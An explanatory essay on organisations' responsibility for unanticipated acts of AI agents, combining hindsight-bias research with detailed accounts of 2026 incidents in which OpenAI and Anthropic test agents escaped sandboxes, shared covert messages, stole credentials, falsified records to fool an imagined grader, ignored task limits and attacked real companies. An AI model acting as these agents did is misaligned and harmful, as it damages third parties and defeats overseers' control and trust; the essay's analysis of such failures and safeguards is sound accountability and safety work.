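# Organisations' responsibility for the unanticipated actions of AI agents

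## What counts as unanticipated, and the kinds of responsibility

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when an Australian government statistics portal blocked its access to some of the data. The agent got around the block and read files that the public cannot see. OpenAI explained that "our models took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

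That statement can describe very different situations. An organisation may not have intended an act that it fully expected, that it would have expected after a little thought, or that nobody could have imagined. "Responsible" can also mean several things, including that the organisation caused the harm, deserves blame or owes money. Whether surprise excuses the organisation or counts against it depends on which of these meanings applies.

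### What an AI agent is, and why nobody writes its steps in advance

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An AI agent is such a model with a goal and tools for acting on other systems: a web browser, a means of running code, and credentials such as passwords and access keys. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's operation as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, repeats the cycle so that no person has to step in between actions.

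Agents differ from older software in how they handle obstacles. A programmer writing a conventional script to download statistics decides in advance what it will do if a site refuses the request, and usually the script stops and reports an error. An agent receives the refusal as more text, from which the model generates the next step as it did the earlier ones. That step might be to give up, try another source, or probe the site for a weakness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) attributes agents' unpredictability to the fact that a model that learned from data produces the plan dynamically, whereas earlier automated systems followed a fixed path. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that people set the goal and supply the means, while the agent decides how to reach the goal. Much of what looks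 like autonomy, he says, is the agent "filling in the blanks we leave for them".

Some agents are also bad at noticing when they should stop and ask. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, placed them at about level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. They carried out sub-tasks alone, but level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence or when it should defer to its owner, and they did not do this reliably. When its access is blocked, such an agent may look for a way around the restriction, whereas a human assistant would probably go back to the boss.

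An organisation that cannot predict what an agent will do can still list what it has been given access to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Somebody granted each of those, so they can be listed, but the list has limits. An open web browser reaches an enormous number of systems, and an agent that discovers a flaw or obtains a password while working enlarges its own action space. An expert quoted in July 2026 by Scimex, an Australian science news service, described an incident of this type, in which the danger built up over a sequence of actions. The expert warned that a change in tools, access, time or safeguards can change the behaviour a great deal. Still, planning only for the actions an agent is meant to take, and ignoring the others open to it, is a recognisable kind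 of safety failure.

An agent can involve up to three parties: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts it to work in a product or process; and the user, who gives it tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the user may itself be another agent, which lengthens the chain of parties. One organisation can fill all three roles, as OpenAI seems to have done in the Medicare case, and it then has no other party to blame.

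### Sandboxes, reward hacking and tests with the safeguards off

Many of the incidents of 2026 began in a developer's own training runs and tests, before any customer had the agent. Developers try to contain such runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from the internet and other systems. The developer typically runs the agent on a simulated computer, cuts its network connections or permits only a short list of addresses, and supplies imitation targets for it to work on. A configuration mistake can defeat all of these measures. Some tasks also rule out complete isolation, since an agent cannot do research on the web without access to it.

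Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In part of an agent's training, the model learns by trial and error. It attempts a task, an automatic scorer grades the attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour that scored well more likely. But the scorer measures a stand-in for what the designers want. If it counts how many of a program's tests pass, rewriting the tests so that they pass scores as well as fixing the program.

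Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a related problem in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Live Science, agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, and in the worst cases an agent created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Configuration errors made the intended goal of some tasks impossible or nearly impossible to reach, and some agents that hit those obstacles looked for other ways forward. One would at least expect this behaviour from a system whose developer has rewarded it for finishing tasks, but whether it is reward hacking in the strict sense depends on how training shaped it, which is hard to establish from outside.

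Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Developers switch them off for some tests because a refusal hides ability. A model that declines to attack a practice target scores zero whether or not it could have succeeded. Developers need to test without refusals to learn how much damage a criminal could do after talking the model out of them. This is a good reason to remove safeguards, but removing them leaves the sandbox and the people monitoring the run as the only protection, and somebody has to decide to accept that risk. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Medicare agent as an internal one "without the typical safeguards seen in public models". According to Live Science, OpenAI has since said publicly that it is reviewing when high-risk tests should have internet access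 or reduced safeguards at all.

### Four things that "unanticipated" can mean

When an organisation calls its agent's act unanticipated, it may be in any of these positions:

- The act was unforeseeable: a reasonably careful organisation could not have expected it, even in general kind. (A cook serves a common fruit, and a guest falls ill from an allergy that no doctor has ever described.)
- The act was foreseeable but unforeseen: nobody there expected it, and a careful organisation would have. (A father leaves a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove and never thinks of the toddler in the room.)
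- The organisation foresaw the general kind of act but not the route. (A dog owner fences the garden, and the dog gets out by way of the compost bin.)
- The organisation foresaw the act and left it unaddressed. (A landlord knows about a rotten stair, puts off the repair, and a tenant falls through it.)

Only an unforeseeable act gives a full excuse. The father is sincerely surprised, but his fault is that he failed to foresee what happened. The landlord is usually in the worst position because he foresaw the risk, but not always. Every landlord tolerates some small risks that would be very expensive to remove, and weighing and accepting a risk is different from noticing it and putting off a decision.

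The dog owner is the hard case, and most disputes about agents will probably land there. Any act is unforeseeable if one describes it narrowly enough. Nobody could have predicted that a particular agent would send particular instructions to a particular government server on 18 June. And any act is foreseeable under a broad enough description, such as "the agent does something harmful". A sensible level of description lies at the point where a precaution follows from it. "An agent that meets a refusal may try to get past it" is general, but it already gives a developer reason to restrict network access, to watch for repeated attempts after a refusal, and to make the agent hand the task back. If the same precaution would have stopped the act whatever the route, ignorance of the route excuses very little. If stopping it required knowledge of the route, ignorance excuses a good deal more. (Courts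 have their own tests of foreseeability, which do not map neatly onto these four positions.)

Each published incident makes it harder to call the next one of its kind unforeseeable. An act also counts as foreseen if one researcher in the organisation predicted it in a memo, even if the team that ran the test never read the memo and was astonished by the result.

### Five kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. An organisation is causally responsible for a harm if the harm would not have happened without something the organisation did, such as training the model, handing over a password or starting the run. The developer, deployer and user can all be causally responsible for the same harm, even if the agent's own actions contributed to it.

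An organisation is to blame only if it was also at fault, meaning that it did something it should not have done, or failed to do something it should have done, and could have acted otherwise. The four positions matter most when deciding blame.

An organisation that owes compensation has a legal duty to whoever suffered the loss. Under negligence law, it pays if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, stress that the American legal system accepts that some accidents involve no negligence. Under strict liability, the organisation pays without proof of carelessness, so whether it anticipated the agent's action may not matter.

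Criminal punishment commonly requires more than carelessness. Live Science notes that it depends on concepts such as knowledge and intent. Since AI systems are not legal persons, a prosecutor has to look for knowledge and intent in the company or its staff.

The duty to explain, repair and prevent is forward-looking. It falls on whoever can carry it out, whether or not anyone has been found at fault. OpenAI accepted a version of this duty in September 2026. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports a statement in which the company acknowledged that it had to expand its disclosure of unintended behaviour and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting it. A company can acknowledge this much without conceding blame or liability.

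An organisation can bear some of these kinds of responsibility without others. Suppose a water company inspects a main on schedule, but the pipe bursts because of a flaw in the metal that no inspection could have found, and floods a shop. The company caused the flood, since it ran the water through the pipe, but nobody there is to blame and there are no grounds for prosecution. The shopkeeper gets compensation if the law makes water companies strictly liable for burst mains; otherwise she may get nothing. Either way, the company has to find out what happened, mend the pipe and check the others from the same foundry. If it neglects the checks and a second pipe bursts, it will be to blame for that flood, because it knew the other pipes might have the same flaw.

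### Hindsight

People who judge whether an organisation should have foreseen an act already know that it happened. Such knowledge tends to make an event seem more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar historical event or clinical case, with four possible outcomes. He divided them at random into five groups. One group learned only that the four outcomes were possible. Each of the other four read an extra sentence saying that a particular outcome had actually happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

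One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who were given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. False endings also raised estimates. The average probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over six runs of the experiment, and students rated the reported outcome as more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more reporting it multiplied its estimated odds, which is a problem for anyone who has to judge a freak accident.

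The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One detail was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students who had no ending rated it at 4.28. After an agent incident, the equivalent would be a line in a log that nobody had reason to single out at the time. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as though they did not know the outcome. The instruction made hardly any difference, and the average gap was still 9.2 points.

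Kamin and Rachlinski used a mock trial to study the question. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a city that had to decide whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter as a precaution against floods. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1 million, so the precaution was worth its cost if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent. Of the students who decided before any flood, 24 per cent wanted the operator. Of those who heard the same evidence presented as a trial after a flood, 57 per cent held that the city should have hired one. A judge's warning about hindsight, with an instruction to imagine other outcomes, did not change the figure. The participants were students deciding alone, and Kamin and Rachlinski concede that the lack of instruction on the burden of proof may have inflated the gap.

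The size of the bias is unsettled. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, reports that later studies found the bias in a wide variety of settings and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. But direct replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations). One failure, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure's result is worded almost identically, so the two may share data. On balance the bias looks real, but its size is too uncertain to justify subtracting a fixed 10 points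 from every judgement of what a company ought to have known.

Using the outcome to judge foreseeability is not always a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have neglected the outcome as a possible source of evidence about how likely an event was beforehand. Fischhoff himself accepts that someone who has seen several nearly identical wars may properly learn from one more. Repetition matters because one strange act in an enormous number of runs reveals little about what a developer should have expected, whereas unsanctioned acts in 10 of 122 runs suggest that the behaviour was not a fluke.

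An organisation's risk assessments, test results and reports of earlier incidents, written before the event, are better evidence of what was obvious than anyone's later impression. Even these need care, because a large developer records many worries, and the one that came true is easy to pick out afterwards. It helps to ask how many other warnings the same people were hearing at the time, and how seriously they took those.

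## OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, collected credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to access the company's systems. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gave dates for both the agents' actions and what its staff had noticed, so readers can compare what staff knew with what they decided at the time.

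### The test and its containment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to turn it into a working attack that retrieves a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI uses the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its products.

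Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other, an internal research model, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and never meant to release it.

The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them reach one shared service, its own copy of a package server called Artifactory. The server could go online to fetch packages, and many of the agents used the same login for it. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this "a highly isolated environment". That description is accurate only if agents use the server just to install packages.

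The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI had planned for | What the agents did | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent without internet access completes a spreadsheet | Tried to get past the network block through the package server, and failed | No alert reported |
| 12–13 May | Agents work separately | Left notes for one another on the server, which became a message board | No alert reported |
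| 26 May | The server fetches packages and nothing else | Used it to reach the internet | Around this date an internal team saw the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents attack only their practice targets | Took administrator control of the server | An alert led responders to the run and the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server stays available | Overloaded it until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline |
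| 7–8 July | A repaired server contains the agents | Got online again and built a new message board | The leaders of the 5 July response did not know what the board meant; tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | No contact with outside companies | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing; Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself |
| 19–21 July | Research systems stay closed to agents | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on the 19th, the link to Hugging Face on the 20th, public disclosure on the 21st |

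### The warnings before the restart

The agent that made the attempt of 8 May was filling in an ordinary spreadsheet, not taking a hacking test. The task referred to online files that the agent could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to make it impossible. After working at it for a long time, the agent attacked the package server to try to get online. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents that came across such notes began to write their own. The shared login already let them write to the server, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

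Somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board by late May. (On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run also wrote to Hugging Face itself, with login tokens that users had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July breach, and its staff may have learned of it only during the later investigation.)

The response to the alert of 27 June is the hardest part of the record to excuse. A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server both to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff let the run continue. Their decision is partly understandable, because a hacking test produces signs of hacking. It is easy to read an alert traced to such a test as a sign that the test is working, and the same people may have correctly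 dismissed many similar alerts. But each exercise gave an agent its own target. No exercise involved messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, or a route into the surrounding network, and the responders had recognised both.

On 5 July, responders recognised that the signs were not normal test activity. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the flaw that had given the agents control. OpenAI reported the flaw to the manufacturer, JFrog, the next day and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what the traffic between agents signified. One team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had seen it in June. The summary's 16-entry timeline skips from 26 June to 4 July,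 omitting the alert in between.

The repairs closed the route the agents had used, but the agents found another and were online again less than two days after the rebuilt server came into service. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the new board. The next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters.

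Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before it or OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. The agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's research systems too, and an alert about that activity exposed them on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service.

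### What the outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, sent its staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to study the agents' behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

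In July OpenAI had said that the agents went to Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR found that many were mainly looking for information that would help them fool a grader. Soon after the board opened, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any exercise, but they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR classified around 60 per cent as mainly seeking information about the grader and roughly 30 per cent as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, though it did not have time to check this classification closely. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags and passed without going to Hugging Face.

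Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions, again with the imagined grader in mind. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always on a small scale. It found only weak and rare signs of agents trying to hide from people.

In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness in the target. A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system. Most carried on, and one explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

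Hardly any of the agents considered turning to a human. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent raised the idea of alerting somebody, but none did so. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." No person was available to respond during the runs, and OpenAI's summary describes the hard exercises as tasks "without a safe exit". The agents saw no easy way to ask for help, though they might still have gone looking for the answer even if they could have handed a task back as impossible.

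METR discloses several limits on its review. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions left out the events of May, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says that the text notes every important removal. The reviewers could not run the research model. They left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. The review is good evidence of what the agents did from 8 to 13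 July, but it provides no evidence on whether OpenAI's staff acted reasonably.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those exercises were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because they were stuck.

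It is less clear whether all 198 are impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of targets cannot be attacked in the intended way, which is more than the share that no model had solved. Models may have found some flags by another route, and OpenAI's scoring may have accepted them.

OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than it lets customers' agents reason, because it wanted to measure the limits of the models' abilities. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

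The training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI reviewed its records and found cases in which an agent had gone out of bounds and scored well for it. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a flaw in the test set-up, got hold of the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set one, so it took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of improvised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks that this grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together using a tool meant for the purpose.

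OpenAI did not want any of this, but its scoring rewarded it. The company says that faulty exercises are hard to eliminate at the scale on which it trains, which is believable. It learned of the trends only afterwards, when it ran automated monitors over the chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works) from millions of past runs.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI has since improved its monitors' ability to spot exactly this type of behaviour, so catching this incident proves little about whether they would catch the next one. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after staff received an alert two weeks before the breach. Under a new OpenAI rule, staff should pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.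 This rule may matter more than the monitor does.

### What OpenAI and others already knew

OpenAI has known about reward hacking for a decade. In 2016 it published the case of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead kept circling to collect the same targets. OpenAI cites the example again in its August summary. The program stayed within its game, but OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a safety document from September 2024, described something much closer to the events of 2026. A fault had kept a hacking exercise from starting, and the model got the flag through a misconfigured test host that it was never meant to use. In May 2026 METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

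*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes the most damaging precedent. It concerns a model that the company had built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a barrier and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one test OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post to GitHub.

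OpenAI paused access to that model, built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging single actions, and then restored limited access. By 20 July access had been back for several weeks, so the escape and the pause came before ExploitGym restarted on 7 July. By then, people at OpenAI had seen a model break out of a sandbox to finish a task, identified persistence as the reason, and built the monitor in response.

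OpenAI did not apply the remedy to ExploitGym. It said in its 21 July statement that it left these safeguards off on purpose because the test was meant to probe hacking ability. That justifies switching off refusals and filters, but it is a much weaker reason to omit a monitor that only watches and alerts someone. A monitor that paused every session involving hacking would have made the test impossible to run, so someone would have had to teach it to distinguish hacking the practice target from hacking anything else. But that seems manageable, and OpenAI has since begun to monitor the reasoning of agents in its evaluations.

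Some of the other missing safeguards may also have taken little effort to add. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. The model's tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. Those instructions might also lower the model's hacking scores, but OpenAI could have tested that before July.

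### "Unintended", "rare" and "hindsight"

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", and there is no evidence to the contrary, but this does not establish whether staff should have expected them.

The company also describes the breach as the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This combination was easier to foresee than that description suggests, because the unsolved exercises were a permanent part of the test, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The events were also connected, since agents went looking for help largely because they were stuck. The agents regained internet access too soon after the restart for it to be a freak coincidence. In METR's data the first runs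 after the restart began at about nine in the evening on 7 July, and OpenAI's log shows agents back on the internet a few minutes after midnight.

It is fair to call it rare for agents to get deep into another company's systems, but not for them to get out of a sandbox. By late July, OpenAI had found nothing else in its records as severe as the Hugging Face breach or on the same scale.

OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight is reasonable for 8 May, when one agent did one odd thing in an enormous amount of training. It is less convincing for 27 June, when people looked at the activity and understood a good part of it. It is not valid for 5 July, when the responders on duty did not know what would follow but still judged the compromise serious enough to shut the server down. OpenAI failed to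 keep the tests off until somebody understood why the agents were cooperating and how they kept getting out.

By 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents could escape from their sandboxes and had blocked one route out, like the dog owner who knows that the dog gets out and has blocked one gap. Nobody there seems to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. But cutting the agents off from the internet would have prevented both another escape and the breach, and OpenAI could have done that without knowing the next flaw. After the breach it removed the package server from the environment and, at first, cut all outbound connections from these sandboxes. Such controls do slow research, as the company says, and on 7 July the delay may have seemed too great for a problem that staff thought they had fixed.

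### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Much of the coverage presented the breach as something the machines did by themselves. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* quotes a broadcaster's headline in which OpenAI says that its technology "acted on its own". Many critics dislike the usual shorthand for this, "rogue", because they think it draws attention away from the people who set up a badly contained test. OpenAI gave the agents a hacking test, hacking tools and a great deal of time, and it removed the filters, so in these critics' view the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked when they hacked. Loris Degioanni similarly remarked that agents fill in the blanks people leave for them. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and he suspected the company of treating any publicity as good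 publicity.

The critics are right that the goal came from OpenAI, but wrong that the agents did as they were asked. The instructions restricted them to one weakness in one target, and the agents' own reasoning shows that many of them noticed the limit and went past it. METR describes some that agreed to run experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing their assigned exercise, because the results would help others to cheat. That is hard to describe as following the task too literally. Playing the incident down also carries a risk. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known attack of its kind by an autonomous system of agents, and complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what it implies.

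The dispute over whether the agents went "rogue" matters less for responsibility than either side supposes. If the agents followed orders, OpenAI gave those orders. Calling them "rogue" would help the company only if their disobedience had been new, but OpenAI had seen agents disobey in the same way before 7 July and started the tests again anyway.

### What counts in OpenAI's favour

The flaws that let the agents out in July were previously unknown, so no check against a list of published faults would have found them. This explains well why the server was vulnerable, but it does little to explain why OpenAI still relied on that server after agents had broken into it in June through a different flaw that was also new.

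OpenAI also stresses that the main model was a research prototype used by only a small number of its staff. This limited access protected OpenAI's customers but not Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, as it apparently was in the Medicare case.

The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it published its own account of the breach. It disclosed its part one day after making the connection. At first it said little more, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions two days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI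 attack*. The July statement omitted the message board, the alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July. But OpenAI published all of that within about five weeks, and most of the evidence against the company comes from its own report. A company that cared only about protecting itself would have left out the advice to let the run continue. OpenAI has yet to explain that advice. In late August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals, a subject outside METR's remit.

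## Anthropic, Meta and Google: breaches during tests run with outside evaluators

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It examined 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. On the first day it found suspicious transcripts and halted all its hacking tests. By the next day it had found break-ins at three real organisations, involving six runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July and made the incidents public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the break-ins.

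Claude reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox through previously unknown flaws. Claude's tests took place in an environment built by Irregular, which checks models for security risks before release. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to attack a made-up company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines had a live connection, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew.

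The people in charge therefore did not know what they had connected the model to or how it would behave there. Not knowing what it was connected to was a mistake about their own equipment, and would have been a mistake even if every model had stayed on its practice target.

Nearly all of them did stay there. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, puts the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But rarity is a weak defence when a company runs so many, because an accident with odds of 1 in 20,000 per run is almost certain to happen at least once in 141,000 runs.

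### How each model responded to signs of a real target

In July Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to what it had told the models. It said Claude thought it was offline and so took the real systems it found for part of the exercise, which Anthropic judged closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On 9 September Anthropic took some of this back in a longer analysis, saying it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had said. For this analysis, staff reran each model from chosen points in its transcript, altering the evidence the model saw, to find out what would have stopped it.

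Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success, then discovered a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming that anything it could reach from the exercise network was part of the exercise. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. The July report mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, but no deletion. Three other runs attacked the same company, and the fact that the target was real did not stop any of the four.

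When staff reran Opus 4.7 from points in that attack, it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time, mostly by reading pages or data. With extra proof that the business was real, the rate was 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 identified what it was attacking, but its reasoning hardly ever addressed whether it had permission.

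Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5. In its exercise, the fictional company's setup instructions told staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. It wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that uploading to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not okay, but in the same passage it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Over more than a thousand further actions, it looked for an email account, a phone number and money to pay for the number. Then it published the package, which stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to get into a live database.

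Anthropic later showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly written this during the run in only about 1 per cent of cases. Stronger evidence just before the model committed to the plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by its original route.

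The internal research model lost its target after 24 hours, when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine. While searching for it, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and decided that it was in a replica. It then broke into neighbouring systems until it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign, because this was the newest of the three models. But when staff reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky. When staff added a command for ending a task whose environment had failed, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

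All these figures come from edited transcripts, and Anthropic used other models to grade many of the results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The differences between conditions are more reliable, and they are enough to reject a general claim that the models could not have known. Opus 4.7 did know, and the research model eventually worked it out. Mythos 5 had the evidence and could read it correctly in another setting, but it is harder to say what it actually believed. When Anthropic tried to look inside the model, it found only weak hints of doubts that the model had not written down.

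The claim would not have helped Anthropic much even if it had been true. If a false belief caused the attacks, that belief came from Anthropic's own prompt. If the models had good reason to doubt the prompt and carried on regardless, the cause presumably lies in how Anthropic trained them. That does not prove carelessness, since a careful developer can still miss a fault. But Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both habits, explaining away inconvenient evidence and acting recklessly to finish a task, in the system cards of earlier models. It had never tested models in the situation most likely to produce this behaviour, a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

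No developer can say that now. In a simulated exercise of this type, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. (An automated auditor was trying to provoke them, so the rates in ordinary tests are probably lower.)

### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's September analysis also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents independently.

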